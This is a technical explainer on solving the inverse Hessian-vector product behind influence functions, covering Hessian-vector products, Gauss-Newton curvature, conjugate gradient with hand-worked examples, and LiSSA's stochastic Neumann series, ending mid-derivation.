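# LiSSA and conjugate-gradient solvers for influence functions

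## Influence scores and the linear system behind them

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model, usually in datasets of a few dozen points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made it practical for machine-learning models, and researchers now use it to trace a model's output back to its training data and to find mislabelled examples.

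The influence formula multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a network with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, so it is impractical to build when p is large. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using two iterative methods to solve the linear system whose matrix is the Hessian and whose right-hand side is the gradient. Conjugate gradient is a classical method for linear systems, and LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) works from random samples of the training data.

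### From one example's weight to a score

Training a model with parameters θ on n examples z₁, …, zₙ minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on example z. Let θ̂ be the minimiser. Influence functions estimate how far the minimiser moves from θ̂ when one example z is given a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead.

Near θ̂ the average loss is roughly quadratic. Its slope there is zero, so a small step Δ changes it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The same step changes the extra term by about ε∇L(z)ᵀΔ, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the parameters. The new minimum lies where the derivative of the sum is zero:

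HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

This is a single Newton step, which moves to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. The neglected terms are of order ε², so −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the exact derivative of the parameters with respect to ε. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n, where linear extrapolation predicts a parameter shift of (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).

Usually the interest lies in something the model does, not in the parameters themselves. The query is the model output whose training-data origins someone wants to find. It can be the loss on a test example, or, as Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, define it for language models, the average log-probability of the tokens in a completion. Write g for the query's gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule the query changes by gᵀΔ, which is −ε gᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). The influence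 score of z is therefore

gᵀH⁻¹∇L(z),

up to a sign and a factor of 1/n on which papers differ. With the sign used here and a test loss as the query, a positive score marks a helpful example, since deleting it would raise the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keep the minus sign in their definition, so for them a positive value marks a harmful one.

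The inverse Hessian matters because it accounts for the rest of the training set. If moving the parameters in some direction would barely raise the loss on the other examples, the curvature in that direction is small and its inverse is large, so an example that pushes the parameters that way has a large effect. Koh and Liang checked this with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many same-label images appeared harmful.

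The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its minimum, and large networks satisfy neither condition. If training stopped early, the gradient of R is not zero. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from such a point splits into a part that is the same for every z and the usual term −εH⁻¹∇L(z), so examples can still be compared near a minimum. A Hessian with zero or negative eigenvalues is a worse problem, and is why most recent work replaces H with a better-behaved matrix.

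### One solve per query

Each of the n examples contributes a p × p matrix of second derivatives, so forming H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. For most networks, H is too large even to store. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, and its Hessian would fill nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes an entry. The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion parameters would fill close to 200 exabytes.

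Read from right to left, the score formula is also wasteful in another way. It applies H⁻¹ to the gradient of every training example, which means n separate solves. But H is symmetric, so the product can go in the other order. Koh and Liang solve once for the vector

u = H⁻¹g,

which they call s_test, and then score each training example as the dot product of u with ∇L(zᵢ). With their 55,000 training images that is one solve in place of 55,000. What remains is one gradient and one dot product per training example, work proportional to np. The catch is that u belongs to a single query, so a second query needs a second solve.

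This vector u is the inverse Hessian-vector product, or iHVP, and computing it means solving the linear system Hu = g.

### Multiplying by a matrix without building it

Iterative solvers use H only to compute Hessian-vector products (HVPs), Hv for a given vector v, so they don't need its individual entries. Each HVP takes little compute.

The reason is that H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Shift the parameters by a tiny amount r along v, and the gradient changes by about rHv. Hence

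Hv ≈ (∇R(θ + rv) − ∇R(θ)) / r,

which costs two gradient evaluations. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, pointed out the weakness of this recipe: r has to be small for the approximation to hold, but a small r means adding tiny numbers to large ones and then subtracting two nearly identical vectors, and each operation loses precision. His fix was to take the limit. Hv is exactly the derivative of ∇R(θ + rv) with respect to r at r = 0, so one can apply the ordinary product and chain rules to every line of the procedure that computes the gradient. The result is a second procedure, about as expensive as the gradient itself, that outputs Hv with no approximation.

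Automatic differentiation software can compute a Hessian-vector product (HVP), Hv, by combining its two modes. Forward mode computes a Jacobian-vector product, which is the change in the outputs for a given direction in parameter space. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, computes a vector-Jacobian product, which is the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Applying forward mode to a backpropagation, in the direction v, gives Hv. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues timed the options for computing HVPs on one A100 GPU in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). In JAX, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient for a ResNet-34 and two transformers, ViT and BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, which they suspected was because the library's newer interface was immature.

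The matrix that most recent work puts in H's place is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. For one example, let y be the network's outputs (for a classifier, the logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities), J the Jacobian of y with respect to θ, and S the small matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to y. The exact Hessian of that example's loss is JᵀSJ plus a term containing the network's own second derivatives. G drops that extra term and averages the rest over the training set:

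G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ.

For any vector v, vᵀGv is the average of (Jᵢv)ᵀSᵢ(Jᵢv). If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, none of these terms can be negative. G therefore has no negative eigenvalues, whatever the network, though it can have zero eigenvalues.

The algorithm computes JᵀSJv from right to left. A Jacobian-vector product gives Jv, multiplication by S is trivial (for cross-entropy, S is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of predicted probabilities), and a vector-Jacobian product applies Jᵀ. Klochkov and Liu replace the Jacobian-vector product with a finite difference. They run the network at θ + δv and θ − δv with δ = 0.01, subtract the logits and divide by 2δ. A third forward pass at θ and a single backward pass through a weighted sum of the logits complete the product. Pearlmutter's warning about rounding also applies here, although the subtraction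 is between logits instead of gradients.

Either product can be computed over the full training set or a small random batch. Conjugate gradient uses the full set at every step, and LiSSA uses a batch.

### The solve as a minimisation

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction: large where the loss rises steeply on both sides, near zero where it is flat, negative where it bends downwards. Applying H⁻¹ divides the part of g along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. That division blows up when an eigenvalue is close to zero, and so practitioners add a positive number λ, the damping, to all of them. The system becomes

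(H + λI)u = g,

with G standing in for H in most recent work. Damping makes the system easier to solve, and it also changes the answer.

Solving this system is the same as minimising

q(u) = ½uᵀ(H + λI)u − gᵀu,

because the gradient of q is (H + λI)u − g, which vanishes exactly at the solution. If every eigenvalue of H + λI is positive, q is a bowl with one lowest point. If even one is negative, q falls without limit along that eigenvector and has no minimum at all. Pearlmutter mentions an alternative that avoids the requirement, minimising the squared length of Hu − g, but it squares the condition number.

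For a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, the condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and it measures how stretched the bowl is. At κ = 1 the bowl is round, and the steepest way down leads straight to the bottom. At large κ the bowl is long and narrow, and a step size small enough to be stable on the steep walls makes slow progress along the floor.

A problem with three parameters is small enough to follow by hand. Let H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), a matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let g = (1, 1, 1), and set λ = 0. The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so κ = 10/0.1 = 100, and Pearlmutter's alternative would face 10,000. The exact solution divides each entry of g by its eigenvalue:

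u = (0.1, 1, 10).

The solution lies almost entirely along the third coordinate, the flattest direction, which contributes −5 of the value q = −5.55 there. Two training examples with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have a plain dot product of 1 with g, but their influence scores are 0.1 and 10. An HVP has the opposite effect, enlarging the first coordinate and shrinking the third, so that Hg = (10, 1, 0.1). A solver has to reach (0.1, 1, 10) by combining such products, and the third coordinate is the hard one to recover.

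### What to check a score against

Researchers can compare a solver's output with the exact answer when there are only three parameters, but nobody has the exact answer for a neural network. They use three substitutes instead, which measure different things.

Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal test of an influence score. It removes z, retrains the model, and compares the actual change in the query with the predicted change, which is the score divided by n. The test is clean on convex problems such as regularised logistic regression, where Koh and Liang found close agreement. The comparison is harder to interpret for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts. Retraining from a random start may end at a different minimum from retraining that begins at the trained parameters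 (the warm-start gap). Damping keeps the predicted parameters close to where they were (the proximity gap). If the original model had not converged, retraining also lets it train for longer, whichever example is removed (the non-convergence gap). Linearisation error comes from treating the response to ε as a straight line, and solver error comes from solving the linear system inexactly. On every task tested, from regression to a small language model, the three gaps outweighed the two errors.

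They therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of retraining, from the trained parameters θˢ, on a modified objective:

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence between the new outputs y on example i and the old outputs yˢ. It equals the loss at y, minus the loss at yˢ, minus the first-order change in the loss from yˢ to y. For a convex loss it is never negative, and it is zero when y = yˢ. With squared error or cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training on the model's old predictions as soft labels. The middle term reweights z, with ε = −1/n for a deletion, and the last term penalises distance from θˢ.

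At ε = 0 the trained parameters minimise this objective by construction, even if training did not converge, so the missing-minimum problem disappears. The slope of Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is zero at θˢ, which removes the term containing the network's second derivatives. The Hessian of the whole objective is therefore exactly G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For this reason, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for a different object, not as an approximation to the old one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for language models.

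Bae and colleagues computed influence with LiSSA and G on networks trained on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of retraining. The Pearson correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
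| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments deleted only 20 examples per network, and the rank correlation with PBRF for LeNet was a much weaker 0.52, so the individual figures deserve some caution, but the overall pattern is clear. Part of it follows from the definition, since PBRF has the same damping and starting point as the influence estimate. High agreement means that the linearisation and the solver were accurate, but not that the scores predict the effect of retraining the model. Bae and colleagues reply that finding influential or mislabelled examples never required exact retraining. That is fair for those uses, but less so for predicting what a model trained on other data would do.

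The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of retrained models. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict the retrained model's output on a query. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over queries. Because it uses ranks, the factor of 1/n doesn't affect it. They report that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable estimate, but training that many is practical only for fairly small models.

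Park and colleagues found that estimators based on influence functions had low LDS on neural networks. A low LDS could mean that the solver stopped too early, or that the influence formula predicts retraining poorly even when solved exactly. PBRF removes the second possibility except for linearisation error, so it is better for evaluating a solver.

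## Conjugate gradient: solving with the whole training set

Conjugate gradient (CG) minimizes the quadratic q(u) by moving along one direction at a time, choosing directions so that no step undoes the progress of an earlier one. Hestenes and Stiefel (1952), in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, presented it as a way to solve n equations in n unknowns in n steps. Running all n steps is impractical for a large model, but CG often gets close to the answer in far fewer.

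### The algorithm

Write A for the damped matrix H + λI, and suppose for now that all its eigenvalues are positive. The residual r = g − Au measures how badly the current guess u fails to solve the system. It is also minus the gradient of q, so it points in the direction in which q falls fastest. CG starts at u = 0, where the residual is g, and takes g as its first search direction d. Each step then has six lines:

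1. Compute the product Ad, which takes one HVP and the addition of λd.
2. Compute the step length α = rᵀr / dᵀAd.
3. Move the solution: u ← u + αd.
4. Update the residual: r ← r − αAd.
5. Compute β, the new value of rᵀr divided by the old one.
6. Set the next direction: d ← r + βd.

The step length in line 2 exactly minimizes q along the line u + αd, so the user has no step size to tune. On that line, q is a parabola in α with slope αdᵀAd − dᵀr. Setting the slope to zero gives the formula in line 2, because dᵀr always equals rᵀr in this algorithm. Line 4 reuses the product Ad from line 1, so each step needs only one HVP. The method stores four vectors the size of the model: u, r, d and Ad.

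Line 6 distinguishes CG from steepest descent, which would follow r at every step. Adding βd makes each new direction conjugate to the old one, meaning that d₀ᵀAd₁ = 0 for the first two directions. Suppose CG has just minimised q along d₀, so that the residual has no component along d₀. Moving by α along d₁ changes that component by −αd₀ᵀAd₁, which is zero because the directions are conjugate. So q is still minimised along d₀ after the move along d₁.

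Each step therefore solves for one direction, and later steps never need to revisit it. Conjugate directions are linearly independent, so p of them span the whole parameter space, and CG reaches the exact solution in at most p steps. The textbook chapter *Conjugate Gradient Methods* proves this and also shows that making each new direction conjugate to the last one automatically makes it conjugate to all the earlier ones, so the algorithm can discard those earlier directions. The proof relies on A being the same matrix at every step.

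### Three steps by hand

Take the earlier example, H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (1, 1, 1) with no damping, whose solution is (0.1, 1, 10). The first direction is g itself. Here rᵀr = 3 and dᵀHd = 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1, so the first step length is 3/11.1, or about 0.27. The full run is:

| Step | α | u | r | rᵀr | q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | (−1.70, 0.73, 0.97) | 4.38 | −0.41 |
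| 2 | 0.73 | (0.09, 1.87, 2.05) | (0.08, −0.87, 0.79) | 1.40 | −2.01 |
| 3 | 5.05 | (0.1, 1, 10) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −5.55 |

The third step gives the exact solution, as expected in theory for three parameters. Stopping earlier would have distorted the influence scores a great deal. The training examples with gradients (1, 0, 0), in the steep direction, and (0, 0, 1), in the flat direction, should score 0.1 and 10. After one step they both score 0.27, which is only a rescaled dot product with g. After two steps the first scores 0.09, which is nearly right, but the second scores 2.05, about a fifth of its true value.

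### Why clusters help

After k steps, CG's u is the combination of the vectors g, Ag, …, Aᵏ⁻¹g with the lowest q. No method that combines the same k vectors, including plain gradient descent, can reach a lower q.

Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, give a useful picture of how the error shrinks. Starting from u = 0, the remaining gap in q after k steps is

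q(uₖ) − q(u*) = Σ ωⱼ P(σⱼ)², with ωⱼ = gⱼ² / (2σⱼ),

where u* is the solution, σⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of A, gⱼ is the component of g along its eigenvector, and P is a polynomial of degree k with P(0) = 1. CG ends up with the polynomial that makes this sum smallest. A polynomial of degree k has k roots, so if A has only k distinct eigenvalues, P can be zero on all of them and k steps suffice. If the eigenvalues sit in k tight clusters, one root near each cluster makes the sum small. Damping helps here, because it turns all the eigenvalues far below λ into a single cluster just above λ.

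The formula also explains why the flat direction came last in the example. That direction has weight ω = 5 out of a total of 5.55, but the first root does not land on its eigenvalue, 0.1, because a root there would multiply the residual in the steepest direction by 1 − 10/0.1 = −99 and leave q about 530 above its minimum. After two steps, the roots are near 9.96 and 0.51, one almost on the largest eigenvalue and the other between the two small ones. Martens and Sutskever conclude more generally that, other things being equal, CG reduces the error in high-curvature directions first.

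### The error bound

When nothing is known about the eigenvalues except the smallest and the largest, the standard guarantee is

‖uₖ − u*‖_A ≤ 2 ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ ‖u₀ − u*‖_A,

where ‖e‖_A = √(eᵀAe) and κ is the condition number of the damped matrix. This norm suits influence scores well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a training example's score is at most ‖uₖ − u*‖_A times the square root of that example's influence on itself, ∇LᵀA⁻¹∇L.

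In the example κ = 100, so the factor is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 9/11, or about 0.82 per step. The bound guarantees an error 100 times smaller after 27 steps. Steepest descent has κ in place of √κ, so its factor is 99/101 and it would need 231 steps for the same guarantee. At κ = 1,000,000, CG needs about 2,650 steps.

The bound is often pessimistic because it ignores eigenvalue clusters. In the three-parameter example it's useless, because the factor of 2 keeps the right-hand side above the starting error for the first three steps, and CG finishes in three. Rounding errors, however, can make CG do worse than the theory predicts. Martens and Sutskever warn that after only 5 to 10 steps, even on a high-precision machine, the iterates can differ significantly from those of exact arithmetic, because the directions gradually lose their conjugacy. The guarantee that CG finishes within p steps assumes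 exact arithmetic, so it may not hold on a real network.

### The price of a step

Each step needs one HVP over all n training examples, which takes O(np) operations. The dot products and vector additions take only a small multiple of p. Running all p steps would take O(np²) operations, the same order as forming the Hessian, so CG saves computation only when it can stop early.

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* that CG converges linearly, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but that every step takes a full-batch product. Koh and Liang had already found that CG required too much computation on large datasets. On their MNIST logistic regression, ten LiSSA runs of 5,000 single-example products gave accurate scores, and those 50,000 products are fewer than the 55,000 in one CG step. If a neural network's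 HVP takes as much computation as two to five gradients, 50 CG steps for one query take as much as the gradients of 100 to 250 training epochs.

### What a fresh batch does to CG

Computing each product on a new random batch reduces computation and works for LiSSA, but it doesn't work for CG. The matrix would change at each step, so the residual in line 4 would mix products from several matrices and no longer be the residual of any one system. The β in line 5 would make the new direction conjugate with respect to the previous batch's matrix, but the next step would use a different one.

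Suppose the H above is the average of two batch matrices, diag(15, 1, 0.1) and diag(5, 1, 0.1), which differ only in the steepest direction, and CG uses the first batch, then the second, then the first again. After two steps, the first entry of CG's running residual is −1.15, while that of the true residual for H is +0.43. With H at every step, the third step would reach the solution, (0.1, 1, 10). Here it ends at about (−0.09, 1.99, 2.32), and q rises slightly, from −1.95 to −1.94.

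Martens and Sutskever report that fresh batches did not work well in practice and made CG diverge in some cases. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that people tracing outputs to training data usually choose the sampled Neumann iteration at the core of LiSSA because CG has trouble with stochastic gradients.

### Holding one batch fixed

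Martens (2010) had faced this problem when training neural networks in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*. Hessian-free optimisation is a form of Newton's method that uses CG at each update to solve (B + λI)δ = −∇f for the parameter change δ, where ∇f is the gradient of the training loss and B is a curvature matrix. Influence functions require solving a system with the same matrix but a different right-hand side.

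He fixed this by drawing one large batch, keeping it for the whole CG run, and changing it only at the next parameter update. CG then works with a single matrix throughout the run, and the program can store the network's activations on that batch and reuse them for every matrix-vector product. He used batches of 7,500 of the 60,000 images for MNIST, 5,000 of 20,000 for a dataset of synthetic curves, and 5,175 of 103,500 for one of faces. He still computed the gradient on the full dataset, since a CG run might need hundreds of products but only one gradient.

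Martens also used G in place of H, because CG can break down on negative curvature. He found that G gave much better search directions even where H had no negative curvature, and that using G took about half the memory and was nearly twice as fast.

Martens started each run of CG from the solution of the previous one, and says that this improved performance by an order of magnitude. It worked because successive updates require solving similar systems. The trick doesn't carry over to influence functions, where a new query generally has an unrelated g, so its run has to start from zero.

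### When to stop

The usual test stops CG when the length of the residual falls below a tolerance. Martens argued against it because CG minimises q, and the residual's length can fluctuate wildly while q steadily falls. The hand-worked run is a mild example, with rᵀr rising from 3 to 4.38 in the first step even though q falls.

His rule watches q instead. It looks back over a window of w steps and stops at step k > w once q(uₖ) is negative and

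(q(uₖ) − q(uₖ₋w)) / q(uₖ) < 0.0005w,

with w equal to 10 or a tenth of the steps so far, whichever is larger. In other words, CG stops when the average improvement falls below 0.05% per step. A window is necessary because progress varies a lot from one step to the next. Checking q costs almost nothing, since q(u) = −½(g + r)ᵀu and CG already has all three vectors. Martens and Sutskever later suggested stopping once the relative improvement over the whole window is below 0.0001, which for a ten-step window is 50 times stricter.

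How strict the stopping rule should be depends on the use. In training, Martens and Sutskever found that stopping early sometimes gives a better update than the exact solution, because the quadratic model is unreliable far from the current parameters. This is a weaker reason to stop early when computing influence scores, because the aim there is to solve the linear system. The error from stopping early is mostly in the flat directions, which may contain most of the solution, as in the example.

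### Preconditioning by a diagonal

CG can also take fewer steps if a change of variables first makes the bowl rounder. In the algorithm, this adds one line that solves My = r for a matrix M that resembles A but is easy to invert. Then y replaces r in the search direction, and rᵀy replaces rᵀr in α and β. If M were A itself, one step would be enough.

Martens used a diagonal M, which takes one division per parameter to invert. For each parameter, he summed the squared gradients of the individual training examples, added λ, and raised the result to the power 0.75. The sums are a rough substitute for the diagonal of G. Computing that diagonal exactly would take about as many backpropagations as the network has outputs. The exponent dampens extreme values.

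In the example, H is diagonal, so dividing by its exact diagonal would solve the problem at once. Dividing by that diagonal raised to the power 0.75 leaves eigenvalues of 1.78, 1 and 0.56, which lowers the condition number from 100 to about 3.2 and the bound's factor from 0.82 to 0.28.

Diagonal preconditioning helps less on real curvature matrices because they have large off-diagonal entries that a diagonal can't capture. Martens and Sutskever report that it tends to be quite effective for deep feedforward networks, where curvature can grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer, but that recurrent networks benefit less.

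### The bias of a fixed batch

If CG uses only one batch S, it converges cleanly, but to the solution of (H_S + λI)u = g, where H_S is the Hessian on that batch instead of the whole training set. Running more steps solves this system more precisely but does not correct the error from using the wrong Hessian.

The error includes bias as well as noise. Suppose that in the example half of all batches show a curvature of 0.05 in the flat direction and half show 0.15. The average is the correct 0.1, but the solutions are 20 and 6.7, and their mean is 13.3 when the right answer is 10. Inversion is convex, so solving with a fixed batch overestimates H⁻¹ on average. Averaging the solutions from many separate batches reduces the scatter but leaves this bias in place, while a larger batch reduces both.

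A small batch can miss some directions. A Gauss-Newton matrix built from B examples with L outputs each has rank at most BL, so 1,000 examples with ten classes cover at most 10,000 directions in a network that may have millions of parameters. In the remaining directions the batch's curvature is zero, and only damping limits the size of the solution. If the batch in the example had no curvature in the third direction and λ were 0.01, the third coordinate would be 1/0.01 = 100, whereas the full data would give 1/0.11, or about 9.

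Martens and Sutskever analyse the same failure in training. When the gradient comes from examples outside the curvature batch, it can point in a direction where that batch has no curvature, and without damping q then has no minimum. They show that computing the gradient and G on the same batch prevents this if the loss is strongly convex. Influence functions can't do this because g comes from the query, which is usually not a training example. The risk is therefore greater than in training, and the practical defences are a large batch and enough damping.

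As a further safeguard, Martens stored solutions at intervals during the run and afterwards stepped back through them for as long as the actual loss improved. An influence calculation could do something similar by evaluating q for each stored solution on a second batch, which takes one extra HVP per solution.

Batch overfitting is still a problem in Hessian-free training. *Training Autoencoders Using Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization with LSMR* (Emirahmetoglu and Stewart, 2025) replaces CG with the iterative solver LSMR and adds a new way of selecting batches to reduce the overfitting.

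### Where CG still makes sense

CG is a good choice when a pass over the data takes little compute and the damped matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Both conditions hold for logistic regression and for small networks with G in place of H. In these cases, CG needs no step size or repeated runs, and its result has no sampling noise.

CG is also useful for checking other solvers. Koh and Liang used an exact CG solve on logistic regression, and its estimates agreed closely with retraining. Their sampled estimator did too, so sampling introduced little error on that problem. They also used CG for a small convolutional network, removing its 100 most influential training examples one at a time.

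A reference solution needs to be checked, because it can have a small residual and still have a large error. After two steps of the example, the third entry of the residual is 0.79, but the third entry of u is off by 7.9, because the error is A⁻¹r and the curvature there is 0.1. With G, every eigenvalue of A is at least λ, so the error in u is at most the length of the residual divided by λ. Recomputing the residual as g − Au takes one more pass over the data and avoids the rounding error that builds up in line 4.

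## LiSSA: estimating the inverse from sampled Hessian-vector products

LiSSA repeats the same simple update and, unlike CG, carries no search directions forward, so it still works when the matrix changes between steps. Each step can therefore use a fresh random batch, which adds noise but doesn't break the method. A step can use one example's HVP instead of all n.

### A series for the inverse

For any number a between 0 and 2, the geometric series gives

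1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

With a = 0.1 the terms are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the sum approaches 10. Ten terms give 6.5, and 44 terms give 9.9. The same identity holds for a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2, since the matrix acts like a plain number along each eigenvector:

A⁻¹ = Σⱼ (I − A)ʲ, with j running from 0 to infinity.

This is the Neumann series. To apply it to the query gradient g, let wₜ be the sum of the terms (I − A)ʲg up to j = t. Multiplying that sum by I − A raises every power by one, and adding g puts back the first term, so

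w₀ = g, wₜ = g + (I − A)wₜ₋₁.

Each step takes one HVP. The program needs to store only g, the current w and the latest product, so memory use is proportional to the number of parameters.

Stopping after T steps leaves out (I − A)^(T+1) A⁻¹g. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, the missing fraction is (1 − σ)^(T+1). If no eigenvalue exceeds 1, this fraction is never negative, so the truncated sum never overshoots. The shortfall is almost zero in steep directions and almost total in very flat ones, similar to the effect of extra damping.

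### Sampling the matrix at every step

Now replace A at step t with Aₜ, the same matrix computed on a fresh random batch:

wₜ = g + (I − Aₜ)wₜ₋₁.

The vector wₜ₋₁ depends only on earlier batches, so it is independent of Aₜ. The expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, and the average of Aₜ over random batches is A. Hence

E[wₜ] = g + (I − A)E[wₜ₋₁],

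which is the exact recursion again. The average result of the sampled method equals the truncated series, whatever the batch size, even if each batch holds one example. Koh and Liang call the result an unbiased estimate of the iHVP. Strictly, it is an unbiased estimate of the truncated series, and its bias relative to A⁻¹g disappears only as T grows.

The argument fails if every step uses the same batch. In the earlier example, the curvature a along one direction is 0.05 in half of all batches and 0.15 in the other half. With one batch throughout, the average of (1 − a)² is (0.95² + 0.85²)/2 = 0.8125. With two independent batches, the average of the product is 0.9² = 0.81, which is the correct value. The gap is small here, but it grows relative to the term at higher powers, and summing it over the series gives the same bias as fixed-batch CG.

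### The original algorithm

LiSSA began as an optimiser. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2017) introduced it in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, first circulated in 2016, to run Newton's method without forming and inverting a Hessian. They worked with convex generalised linear models such as logistic regression, in which the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through their dot product with the example's input vector x. The Hessian of the loss on one example is then cxxᵀ for some number c. Its product with a vector b is c(xᵀb)x, which takes one dot product and one rescaling to compute, and even less work if most entries of x are zero.

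The algorithm first uses any ordinary gradient method to bring the parameters close to the minimum, then takes approximate Newton steps. Each step computes the exact gradient over the full dataset, runs the sampled recursion S1 separate times to a depth of S2, averages the S1 results, and subtracts the average from the parameters. Papers on influence functions use only the recursion and the averaging, so in that literature "LiSSA" usually means the inner loop, or stochastic Neumann iteration. S1 corresponds to the number of repeats R, and S2 to the number of steps T.

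The analysis assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least some positive constant, and that no single example's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1. The second assumption is stronger than the series needs to converge, but it guarantees that I − Aₜ never enlarges a vector, whichever example the sampler draws. Without such a guarantee, sampling noise alone can make a run diverge.

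Under these assumptions each Newton step at least halves the distance to the minimum, with high probability, if S1 and S2 are large enough. The depth controls truncation. Let κ be the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. Agarwal and colleagues bound the truncation error of the inverse by

κ exp(−S2/κ),

and require S2 ≥ 2κ ln(4κ). At κ = 100 that is 200 × ln 400, or about 1,200 steps. The bound is then 1/(16κ), roughly 0.0006, for an inverse whose largest eigenvalue may be 100. Their proof only uses an error below 1/16, which about 740 steps would already guarantee.

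The number of runs, S1, controls noise, and its theoretical requirement is far higher, of order κ² ln(d/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This κ is an even more pessimistic ratio, the largest curvature of any example divided by the smallest. When κ is 100, the constants in the proof put the requirement at more than 70 million runs.

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regressions on four datasets of about 8,000 to 100,000 examples, scaling each input to unit length to keep the Hessians bounded. One run (S1 = 1) was enough, with S2 set to about κ ln κ, which typically equaled the number of training examples. A Newton step therefore took one pass over the data for the gradient and about one more for the recursion. They conjecture that a constant S1 is always sufficient but leave the proof open.

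That result transfers only partly to influence functions. An optimiser recomputes the exact gradient after every Newton step, so each step only has to halve the distance to the optimum, and the next can correct its errors. An influence calculation solves its system only once, so any remaining error directly affects the scores. The depth requirement transfers directly. When Agarwal and colleagues lowered the regularisation strength from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ on the text dataset RealSIM, which raises κ, an accelerated gradient method overtook LiSSA. They attribute this to LiSSA's running time, which grows at best in proportion to κ, and note that CG on a subsampled Hessian would reduce the depth from order κ to order √κ.

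### The version for influence functions

Koh and Liang made two substitutions. The query gradient g replaced the training gradient as the starting vector, and Pearlmutter's general HVP replaced the shortcut for linear models, so the recursion could run on any twice-differentiable network. With damping and scaling included, the procedure is:

```
for r = 1, …, R:
    w ← g
    for t = 1, …, T:
        draw a random batch of B training examples
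        h ← (HVP of w on the batch) + λw
        w ← g + w − ηh
    uᵣ ← ηw
return the average of u₁, …, u_R
```

The estimate uses R × T × B single-example HVPs in total. Koh and Liang's basic version has B = 1, but they suggest larger batches for stability, especially on non-convex models. They also average over the R repeats to reduce variance.

The series diverges if any eigenvalue of the damped matrix exceeds 2, so the matrix is multiplied by a scaling factor η to shrink it. In the three-parameter example, H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (1, 1, 1). Without scaling, the first coordinate of w would run 1, −8, 73, −656 and keep growing in magnitude. Multiplying by η = 0.1 reduces the eigenvalues to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Koh and Liang note that a safe value can be calculated for linear models with bounded inputs. Otherwise, they treat the scaling as a setting to tune until the series converges.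 Some papers, including that of Bae and colleagues, divide by a large number instead, so their scale corresponds to 1/η.

The last line of the outer loop is easy to forget. If w stops changing, then w = g + w − η(H + λI)w, which means

(H + λI)w = g/η.

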